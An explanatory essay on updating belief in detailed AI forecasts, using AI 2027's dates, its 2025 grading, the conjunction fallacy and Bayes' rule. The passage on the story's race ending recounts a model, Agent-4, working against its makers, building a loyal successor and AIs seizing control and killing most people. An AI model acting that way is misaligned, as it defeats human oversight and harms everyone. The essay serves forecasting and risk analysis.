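# Revising detailed AI scenario forecasts when some of their predictions fail

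## What is a scenario forecast, and what does AI 2027 claim?

A scenario forecast is a single detailed story of the future, with dates and quantities, that its authors present as plausible or most likely. Writers on artificial intelligence use these forecasts to work out how AI might come to do AI research, how fast it would then progress, and how companies and governments would respond. Within months, some of a forecast's many small claims turn out wrong and others right, and readers have to decide how much of the rest they still believe.

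The best-known scenario forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025. It describes a path from the clumsy AI agents of that year (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to machines that outdo the best human at every cognitive task by December 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced the forecast.

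### Stories, planning sets, timelines and models

Planning scenarios read much like scenario forecasts, but planners write several contrasting stories, attach no probability to any of them, and ask whether a decision would hold up in each. Planners at the oil company Shell made the method famous in the 1970s. A recent example is *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank CFG. Its team chose nine yes/no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold. From the 512 possible combinations of answers, they discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. CFG calls the result "not predictive". Such a set can omit what later happens, but a single event can hardly refute it, because nobody claimed that any particular story would come true.

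A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone, rather than a story about how events unfold. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when an AI will be able to do all of a leading company's coding. Eli Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. Nikola Jurkovic's median was 2028, and three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch jointly gave a median of 2033.

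These numbers come from a simulation model, which draws a value for each uncertain quantity, computes an arrival date, and repeats the process until the dates form a distribution. One of the two models that Lifland and Jurkovic built extrapolates the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate was that the horizon was doubling every four and a half months as of March 2025. Jurkovic's central guess was that full automation of coding needs a horizon of a month and a half, or about 250 working hours, which is ten doublings away. At a constant pace, ten doublings take 45 months and end in December 2028. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which Jurkovic gave a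 40% chance, they take 29 months and end in August 2027. The full model also adjusts for cost, speed and the help that AI gives along the way, but even this simpler calculation shows that one assumption about the curve's shape can move the date by 16 months.

Forecasters' own estimates can also differ from their models' outputs. Lifland's version of this model had a median of 2027, but his own median was 2030, partly because he suspected that the model was missing things. The FutureSearch forecasters make a similar point in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, that it is difficult to include every factor in one framework.

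### How the authors wrote it

Lifland described the work in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He wrote most of a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, who supplied the overall vision. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them engaging.

The stated goal of AI 2027 is "predictive accuracy." Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period assuming the first had happened, and so on to an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the text.

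The story in AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is mostly not a dramatisation of the simulation models. According to Lifland, the computing forecasts came early and went straight into the text, but the timeline and takeoff forecasts came late, when changing the dates would have meant a lot of rewriting. (Takeoff is the period from the automation of coding or AI research to AI far beyond human ability.) The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise the two forecasts mainly set out reasoning that the authors already had. In the comments under a forum copy of the story, one of the authors told a reader that they had nearly finished writing before METR published its trend. An error in the timeline model therefore weakens the published support for 2027 but does not affect the intuitions that first produced the date.

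Lifland says the authors aimed for the most likely course on the big questions, then filled in specifics they knew were improbable. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs in the story end up with.

### What happens in the story

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which leads its rivals by three to nine months. In mid-2025 its agents impress in demonstrations but are unreliable in use. By late 2025 it is building data centres that can train a model with 10^28 arithmetic operations, compared with 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, and focusing on AIs that help with AI research. China pools its AI companies in mid-2026. By the end of that year the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil and the stock market has risen 30%.

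Events speed up in 2027. Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2 (the numbers that make up a trained AI) in February, and a month later its successor automates coding. *AI 2027* dates four milestones on the way up:

| Milestone | Definition | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
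| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

Lifland and Jurkovic set a stricter test for the superhuman coder. With 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Later forecasts by the same group use the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher has a comparable test: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

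In AI 2027, events move from one milestone to the next because AI speeds up AI research. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research with AI improves algorithms as much as a week and a half without it. In the scenario, the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and about 50 in September.

These figures differ from uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up people's work on a particular kind of task. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each running 30 times as fast, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because research needs more than coding. AI-attributable acceleration, the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI progress, is smaller still. AI 2027 assumes that better algorithms account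 for about half of progress and growing computing power for the rest. AI does not yet speed up the growth of computing power, so a multiplier of 10 raises the overall pace about fivefold.

In October 2027 someone leaks a memo with evidence that Agent-4, the newest model, is working against its makers. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, AIs take over the economy and the military, and in mid-2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the company changes to a safer way of building AI, its systems turn out to share human goals, and they make a deal with a Chinese AI that doesn't share those goals. The authors wrote the race ending first, and it was the course that seemed most plausible to them. The slowdown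 ending describes what success would look like, though Lifland says they tried and failed to write a realistic version in which humanity had a comfortable margin.

### Which claims readers can check early

The claims in *AI 2027* fall into kinds that become checkable at quite different times.

| Kind of claim | Examples | When readers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | In 2026, 38 gigawatts of power for AI worldwide and $35 billion of revenue for OpenBrain | During 2026 and early 2027, from accounts and estimates |
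| Capabilities | Unreliable agents in 2025; a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Soon after release, or later if a company keeps the model to itself |
| Feedback | A multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 10 in June 2027 | From 2026, but only by indirect estimate |
| Political reactions | China pools its AI companies in mid-2026; spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027 | On the date, if the capabilities that provoke the reaction have arrived |
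| Outcomes | AI takeover by 2030, or continued human control | Between late 2027 and 2030 |

AI 2027's predictions about inputs are the easiest to check, though their definitions need care. The scenario's dashboard gives a trillion dollars of "global AI capex" for 2026, but the small print defines this as the cost of owning all the computing in use, not a year's spending. Capabilities become harder to observe as the story advances, because OpenBrain withholds its best models from January 2027 onward. The AI R&D progress multiplier is harder still to check, because it compares a company's actual progress with the progress it would have made without AI, and nobody observes the latter.

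AI 2027 marks a break in its method at the end of 2026. Up to that point, it mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, the pace depends on the feedback from AI speeding up AI research, and AI 2027 says that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in its story. The claims that readers can check first therefore rest on different reasoning from the claims that matter most to them. A correct forecast of data-centre spending is only weak evidence about whether automated coders will set off a takeoff.

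### Mode and median

The title names a year, and many readers took it for the date by which the authors expected superhuman AI. It was their mode, the single most likely date. The median, the date with half the probability before it and half after, was later. The two come apart whenever a distribution has a long right tail, as forecasts of new technology usually do: a milestone can slip by decades, but it cannot arrive before today. Take an invented forecast made at the start of 2026:

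| Year of arrival | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031–2035 | After 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Running total | 10% | 30% | 45% | 55% | 65% | 85% | 100% |

In this forecast, 2027 is the most likely single year (the mode), but the median is 2029 and there is a 70% chance of arrival after 2027.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives medians at publication of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the drafting began. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing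 AI 2027*, Alexander explains that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

Anyone measuring a revision needs to distinguish the mode from the median. Several newspapers compared the old mode with newer medians, as AI Futures Project complained, and so misstated the size of the change. In the invented forecast above, that comparison would show a two-year delay even though the forecaster had not changed any numbers.

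A mode is also hard to apply to a whole story. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month of some very strange event. A writer who picks the most likely outcome each month would never include one, even though the chance of at least one in two years is about 52%. The authors tried to correct for this, but Lifland thinks they probably did not go far enough.

### Weighing a miss

How far a failed prediction should lower confidence in a claim depends on how surprising the failure would be if the claim were true, compared with how surprising it would be if the claim were false. Bayes' rule makes this exact. In its odds form:

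posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. Suppose a reader gives a 25% probability, or odds of 1 to 3, to the claim that AI will speed up AI research enough to cause rapid further progress within a few years. Most of the scenario depends on this core claim. AI revenue then falls short of the scenario's figure. The reader judges that a shortfall was 40% likely if the core claim is true and 80% likely if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5. The odds drop to 1 to 6, and the probability to about 14%. Next, a prediction about coding ability comes true. Taking the shortfall as given, the reader had thought this 90% likely if the core claim is true and 60% likely if it is false, so the ratio is 1.5. The odds recover to 1 to 4, or 20%. If the reader had thought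 the shortfall equally likely either way, it would not have changed the probability of the core claim.

In this example, some of the story's claims fail while others hold. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), also had mixed results. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with predicting sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scenario expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. Astral Codex Ten also notes that the expected rise in AI-written propaganda did not appear. The first two errors placed events too late, so they count against the story's dates but hardly against its picture of fast progress in AI.

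## What does one wrong detail say about the rest of a scenario?

AI 2027 makes dozens of claims about what will happen and when. A reader who gives ten of them an 80% chance each should expect two to fail on average, so one wrong detail is not very surprising. Its implications for the other nine depend on why the reader believed them. If each claim rests on separate evidence, one failure leaves the rest as likely as before. If all ten depend on the same belief, such as that AI progress will stay fast, one failure can make most of the others unlikely.

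Readers find it hard to judge what one wrong detail implies about the rest of a scenario, partly because each added detail often makes a story more convincing even though it makes the story less likely to come true.

### Why added detail convinces

The chance that two things both happen cannot be greater than the chance that either one of them happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The probability that Chinese spies steal Agent-2 and AI then automates coding is lower than the probability that AI automates coding, because AI could also automate coding without the theft. This is true whether or not one event helps cause the other.

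Psychologists call a breach of this rule the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who was 31, outspoken and a former philosophy student with strong views on discrimination. They asked people to rank statements about her by probability. Most ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". When told only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right. The people given the full description had ranked the statements by how well they fitted it instead of by how probable they were.

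In a forecast, the added detail is more often a cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students which was more probable, that a man picked at random had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. Of these students, 58% wrongly chose the second. When the age belonged to a different man, the error rate fell to 29%, so the link between age and heart attacks caused much of the error. A motive has the same effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude by how likely it was. Only 23% ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict. In a second group, where the possibility was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did, even though the version without a motive also covers killings out of revenge or in self-defence.

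Tversky and Kahneman then tried the experiment on forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about 1983. In July they asked similar questions of 115 participants at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. For each question, one group estimated the probability of an outcome, and another estimated the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause. They answered on a nine-step scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more, and the table gives the geometric means of their answers.

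| Respondents | Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Added cause | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood drowns more than 1,000 people (anywhere in North America if alone) | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |

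The forecasters rated an invasion and a break in relations more than three times as probable as a break in relations for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are. If Russia did invade Poland, a break in relations would seem quite possible, and that impression raises people's estimate of the chance that both happen.

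Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a crisis that the others had not considered, and could reasonably have raised their estimates as a result. But they should then have raised their estimate for a break in relations from any cause by at least as much. Similarly, AI 2027 may show readers a way for AIs to take over that they had never considered, and they may rightly think a takeover more likely afterwards. But they would be wrong to think the whole story, with its spies, leaked memo and dates, more likely than a takeover of any kind.

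How often people make this error depends on how the question is worded. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies rather than probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own data support much of this. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage had had one and were over 55, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. Asking first for the percentage over 55 cut the errors to 31%. Asking "how many of the 100 participants" cut them to 25%, and doing both cut them to 11%. A reader can use the same method on a scenario by asking in how many of 100 possible versions of the next two years China pools its AI companies, in how many spies steal a leading model, and in how many both happen. Unlike the men in a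 survey, these futures are imaginary, so the reader still has to guess the counts.

### Imagining several futures

People often counter a story that is too persuasive by writing several. Consultants sell scenario exercises to companies on the theory that managers who have pictured many futures should be less sure of any one of them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this idea on political experts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* (results summarised in Econlib, 2006). He had them work through a range of scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy.

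Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they must when exactly one of the outcomes will happen. After it, the experts gave nearly every outcome a higher probability, and their average total on Canada reached 158%. They also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen.

Tetlock divided his experts into hedgehogs, who explain events through one big theory, and foxes, who are more open-minded, draw on many ideas and usually forecast better. According to Econlib, the foxes who specialised in the country in question inflated their estimates the most, while hedgehogs were less prone to this because they tended to scoff at odd possibilities. In Tetlock's account, an expert starts from a vague idea, such as Canada breaking up, and fills in one path after another: Quebec leaves, the Maritime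 provinces cling to Ontario, Alberta looks to the United States. Each path is vivid and plausible, and each one makes it harder to keep the alternatives in mind.

A forecaster whose probabilities add up to 158% can at least tell that something has gone wrong. The simplest fix is to divide every figure by 1.58, which turns a 40% estimate into about 25%, but this assumes that the exercise inflated every probability in the same proportion. Someone who has read only one scenario can't make this check because they have no total.

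Lifland told AXRP that AI 2027 has two endings partly out of worry that a single ending would make the authors look more confident than they were. Tetlock's results give some reason to doubt that a second ending helps, because readers may come away finding both endings more likely than before. Both endings also follow the same story up to the committee's vote in late 2027, so the second offers no alternative to anything earlier. The comparison with Tetlock's work is inexact because his experts built scenarios about countries they knew, while most AI 2027 readers encountered a finished story.

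### Ten claims, with and without a shared cause

If ten claims from a scenario are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, the probability that all ten hold is 0.8^10, or about 0.11.

Now suppose that the ten claims share a cause, such as continued fast progress in AI, and that this cause is 0.8 likely. Each claim is 0.98 likely if the cause is present and 0.08 likely if it is absent. Taken singly, each claim is exactly as likely as before:

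0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.8

But the probability that all ten hold is six times as high:

0.8 × 0.98^10 + 0.2 × 0.08^10 ≈ 0.65

A reader who goes through the claims one at a time and asks whether each is plausible cannot tell these two cases apart. The difference appears when a claim fails. In the independent case, any other claim stays at 0.8. In the shared-cause case, the failure was only 0.02 likely if the cause is present but 0.92 likely if it is absent, so Bayes' rule cuts the probability of the cause from 0.8 to 0.08:

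(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.92) = 0.08

After one claim fails, the probability of any other claim is 0.08 × 0.98 + 0.92 × 0.08, or about 0.15. The chance that all nine remaining claims hold falls from 0.67 to 0.07, below the 0.13 it would be if the claims were independent. A long scenario is credible because its claims fit together, and for the same reason one failed claim reduces its credibility more.

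That calculation supposes that the miss comes first, before anything else is known. Real scenarios soon collect a mixture of hits and misses, and a mixed record can look quite different:

| Record so far | Next claim, if independent | Next claim, if the cause is shared |
|---|---|---|
| No results yet | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One miss | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| One hit | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| One hit and one miss | 0.80 | 0.54 |
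| Three hits and one miss | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Three hits would be very unlikely without the shared cause, so they make that cause almost certain. The miss then looks like the kind of failure that occasionally happens even when the cause is present. A critic who cites only the miss therefore leaves out most of the evidence, and a defender who counts only the hits leaves out evidence too.

The example is simpler than any real forecast because every claim in it depends on the same cause to the same degree. In AI 2027, the dates of the four milestones are closely linked, so if a superhuman coder arrives a year late, the milestones forecast for August, November and December 2027 will almost certainly miss their dates too. A 30% rise in the stock market depends on much besides AI, so if it doesn't happen, that casts much less doubt on the other claims. A correct prediction also supports only the claims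 that share its cause, so correct predictions about the trends of 2026 do little to support the claims about takeoff. Deciding which assumption a particular miss counts against is a separate problem.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps as if they were independent is often a mistake, known as the multiple-stage fallacy. It gives critics an easy way to dismiss any long scenario. They list ten steps, give each a reasonable-sounding probability, multiply, and conclude that the scenario is close to impossible.

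Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps is valid only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. In the shared-cause example, the first claim has a probability of 0.8. Once it has come true, the second has a probability of 0.96, and each later claim has a probability of about 0.98 if all the claims before it have come true. The product is 0.65. Multiplying ten 0.8s, because each claim looks 0.8 likely from today, gives an answer about six times too low. That method also makes the answer depend on how finely the critic divides the story. If a step with a probability of 0.8 is split into three parts and each part is given 0.8 again, the step's probability drops to 0.51, though nothing about the world has changed.

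The product is also the probability of only one route to the outcome. In AI 2027's race ending, AIs take over after a theft by Chinese spies, a leaked memo and a 6–4 vote, but they could take over without any of these. If four stories end in takeover, no two of them can both come true, and each has a probability of 0.11, then the probability of takeover is at least 0.44. Tversky and Kahneman point out that judging by scenarios makes an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more likely than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. A reader swept up in a story can neglect the other routes, and so can a critic who multiplies the probabilities of its steps and concludes that the outcome won't happen.

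Defenders of a scenario can take these points too far. Even if the steps depend closely on one another, the whole story can be no more likely than its least likely step. By Lifland's own estimate for the AIs' goals, the story as written was at most about 20% likely. Other routes make the outcome more likely but not the story, and many of them reach the outcome at a different date. Defenders who treat the steps as connected when estimating how likely the story is must also accept that one failed step makes the others less likely.

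Breaking a story into steps is still useful if forecasters use conditional probabilities. Students in the health survey made about half as many errors when they had to estimate each part before the combination.

### Why the likeliest next step can lead to an early date

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time. A story built by choosing the likeliest next step can end earlier than its author's best guess for the end date, because a step that will most likely take three months can finish at most three months early but can easily finish nine months late.

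Suppose that a story has four independent steps, each with a 50% chance of taking 3 months, a 30% chance of taking 6 and a 20% chance of taking 12. A writer who picks the most likely duration for each step gets a total of 12 months. But that is the fastest possible result, and its probability is 0.5^4, or about 6%. The most likely total is 24 months, with a probability of 19%, and the median is 21 months.

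If delays tend to come together, the gap changes. In the extreme case where all four steps take equally long, 12 months is again the likeliest total, at 50%, though the average is still about 23 months. The effect on the headline year is probably modest, because AI 2027 did not derive that year by adding up steps. The effect on the spacing of events within the story is probably larger.

Leaving surprises out of a scenario can also make its timeline too slow, because some of them, such as breakthroughs in algorithms, would speed up AI progress. AI 2027 includes specific breakthroughs anyway, although its authors knew that each was individually less likely than not.

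Which outcome is most likely also depends on how finely the writer divides the possibilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI ends up with the goals its makers intended, and a 10% chance for each of seven other sets of goals. The intended goals are the most likely single set, but the AI will probably have different ones. AI 2027 first chooses the broad category it treats as more likely, unintended goals, and then one specific version of it. If a real AI turned out to have a different set of unintended goals, the scenario would be wrong about the specific goals but right that they were unintended.

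### The dispute over detail

In the AXRP interview, Lifland grants that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but he argues that it is still worth working out specific hypotheses, even individually unlikely ones. He says that people had often said that AIs might take over but had not worked through how it would happen. A concrete story lets readers point to an event and say that it would not happen, or would happen differently. It also helps people who agree with the story decide what to work on.

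Another reason he gives is that a scenario reaches more people and feels more real to them than an abstract argument. This is harder to count in its favour, because the forecasters in Istanbul also mistakenly found a break in relations easier to believe when it came with a story.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, is among those who say the detail in AI 2027 makes it seem more rigorous than it is. A figure such as 38 gigawatts, or a month such as March 2027, suggests that someone calculated it, which is largely true of the computing figures. The criticism is stronger for the date of the superhuman coder, which the authors had largely settled before they finished the timeline model.

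Both sides can be right, because the same detail can make a claim easier to check and make the whole story seem more probable than it is. The defence of detail is strongest when the authors have said beforehand how likely a detail is and what its failure would mean. If they can say after each miss that the part was never meant literally, the detail has made the story more persuasive without making it easier to test. Tetlock heard a similar excuse from experts whose forecasts had failed. Readers who know that Lifland, one of the authors, gave the AIs' goals in the story at most a 20% chance will not conclude much if those goals turn out wrong, and will not be much impressed by how precisely the story describes them.

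Mocking single details can lead authors to write scenarios with fewer strange events than they expect. Lifland notes that each strange event an author adds gives critics more "ammo", because that exact event will very probably not occur.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability, but highly misleading as the main way to estimate that probability. On that view, a reader can learn from AI 2027 that a fast takeoff could happen and roughly how, but should get its probability from another source, ideally before reading the story.

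## How is a scenario graded against events?

It is better to grade a scenario by how fast events are moving compared with its story than by counting hits and misses. If the story has a company earning $18 billion a year, then $17 billion and $5 billion are both misses, but $17 billion would mean that events are nearly on schedule. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) therefore uses a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed that the scenario depicted. A multiplier of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast as depicted.

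### From a sentence to a number

Graders first list every claim that has a date and a quantity. They check what had happened by each date, turn each result into a multiplier, and combine the multipliers into one figure. The February grading used 15 such predictions.

One of them concerned SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. AI 2027 forecast that AI agents would solve 85% of them by mid-2025, from a starting point of 72%. The best actual score by then was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The simplest multiplier divides the actual gain by the predicted gain:

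(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) ≈ 0.19

This result depends heavily on when the grader checks. By the end of 2025 the best score was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. That is a gain of 8.9 points in nine months, against a forecast of 13 points in about five, or 0.38 times the forecast pace. A grader can also compare times instead of scores. In a reply to the forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a commenter who tracks 53 of the scenario's claims estimated that scores reached 85% ten to twelve months late. By that estimate, the rise took 15 to 17 months instead of the forecast five, or about 0.3 times the forecast pace.

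Comparing times also works for quantities that grow by a percentage each year, such as a company's value. In AI 2027, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out and reached $500 billion in October. The rise took about six months instead of two or three, so it happened at between a third and a half of the predicted pace. The authors calculated 0.44.

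### The grades for 2025

Overall, AI Futures Project put progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the depicted pace, but the categories differed widely.

| Category | Prediction | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 on the simplest calculation |
| Time horizon | A curve for METR's 80% horizon | Growth close to one version of the curve | 1.04 or 0.66 |
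| Revenue | $18 billion a year for the leading company | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | Slightly above 1 |
| Valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) | 0.44 |
| Uplift | A rising speedup of AI software research | About the level the authors had assumed for early 2025 | 0.17 |
| Computing power | Seven separate predictions | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run | Near 1 |

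The exception for computing power is uncertain. AI Futures Project's best guess was that no company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. But companies reveal so little about training that the group could not rule one out.

The time horizon has two grades because a graph that the authors shared in 2025 contained an error. The horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace forecast by the curve on that graph. It grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model, taken from the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The authors say that their newer model would have produced a grade between the two if they had used it in April 2025.

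The right grade depends on what the grader wants to know. Readers saw the faulty graph, so 0.66 is a fair grade for what the authors told the public. The 1.04 figure grades the reasoning that the graph was meant to show, and it is the better guide to whether that reasoning still holds. But correcting an old forecast after results have started to arrive may make it look more accurate than it was, so it is safer to publish both figures, as the authors did.

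Uplift has the lowest grade, 0.17, and is the category closest to the core claim that AI will speed up AI research. The grade is easy to misread because nobody can observe uplift directly. The forecasters instead compared their latest estimate with their April 2025 estimate, which they had since decided was too high, mainly because of a METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

An invented example shows the effect on the grade. Suppose that a scenario starts with an uplift of 1.3 and forecasts 1.7 a year later. It then turns out that uplift really started at 1.0, and a year later it is 1.4. Uplift has grown by 0.4, exactly as forecast. Measured from the old starting value, though, it has grown by only 0.1 of the forecast 0.4, so the pace is 0.25.

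Kokotajlo says that the real case was similar, with uplift rising about as steeply as expected but from a lower level. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project called the grade "arguably" too harsh and said it wished it had better estimates. AI was still speeding up research less than in the scenario, but the grade of 0.17 does not mean that uplift was growing at a sixth of the forecast rate.

### How the averaging changes the total

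The headline figure of 65% comes from averaging within each category and then across categories. Variations on this method gave 58% to 66%. When AI Futures Project weighted all 15 predictions equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

The totals differ because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. If those seven were exactly on pace on average, the other eight must have averaged only about 0.53:

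(15 × 0.75 − 7 × 1) / 8 ≈ 0.53

The authors preferred to average categories, and so published the lower figure, because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. This reason is sensible, but the choice of categories is still a matter of judgement. For example, revenue and valuation share a category with an average of 0.80, and giving each its own category would change the total.

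An average can also hide a delay. Suppose a milestone needs two inputs, one arriving at 1.5 times the forecast pace and the other at 0.5 times. The mean pace matches the forecast, but the milestone takes twice as long as forecast because it needs the slower input. If automated coding depends more on AI ability than on data centres, building data centres on time can't make up for slow progress in ability.

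In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Kokotajlo's own estimate was about 75%. They had dropped some predictions whose dates had passed, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the scenario did badly, and the computing figures for late 2025, where it mostly did well. They also split uplift into one estimate for publicly available AI and another for the models that companies use internally. They did not grade the leading Chinese company's computing budget because they lacked data.

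The two figures summarise different sets of predictions, so the rise from 65% does not measure how much faster AI progressed in 2026. Some of the improvement was real. Lifland told a reader in the spring that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuation, at 0.44 a few months earlier, was now about on trend. A precise total is unreliable when one of its categories can move that far in a few months.

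In November, AI-attributable acceleration, a measure closely related to uplift, seemed to move ahead of the scenario. After studying Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, on a score that combines many tests. It also guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI would be making progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI-attributable acceleration was five months ahead of AI 2027.

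That conclusion rests on weak evidence. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to attribute to AI. METR also believes that growth in computing power cannot account for the change, but it removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report. METR acknowledges that its 80% figure is a guess, and the findings concern only one company.

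### Grading the parts without numbers

Much of AI 2027 describes events without giving quantities. The AI Futures Project went through these passages sentence by sentence and judged most of them on pace.

The scenario predicted that companies would advertise AI agents in 2025 as personal assistants that could order food or fill in a budget, and that few people would use them. OpenAI released such an agent in July 2025 and demonstrated it booking a trip. As predicted, it struggled to attract users. The scenario also predicted that coding agents would work more like employees. The authors judged this broadly right, though they did not see much use of agents through workplace chat programs such as Slack, which the scenario had specifically mentioned.

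Other correct predictions count for much less. The scenario described a company that trains its AI to follow a written specification of good behaviour. Companies were already doing this in April 2025, and the forecasters admit that it was an easy prediction. Its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, because it would have come true whether or not AI was heading for a takeoff.

The scenario's clearest miss for 2025 was the size of the leading company's advantage. The grading put the real lead at zero to two months, while the scenario gave OpenBrain, its fictional leader, three to nine. One reader complained that the grading did not name the real leader, and doubted that any company was ahead overall, since different companies led in different areas.

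In August, the authors called the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. They found more wrong with the section on the middle of the year, in which China pools its AI companies and makes computing power a priority, because they thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. The same section's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones held up better, since one index of AI ability showed a gap of about four months. A single pass-or-fail grade for the section would hide that it failed to predict a political decision but did better on a trend.

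Vague wording makes some claims almost impossible to prove wrong. AI 2027 said that companies would "frequently" update their models instead of finishing them once. Its authors counted this as correct because releases had become more frequent. A reader had taken it to mean something closer to daily retraining on the latest news, and gave it a B or B minus.

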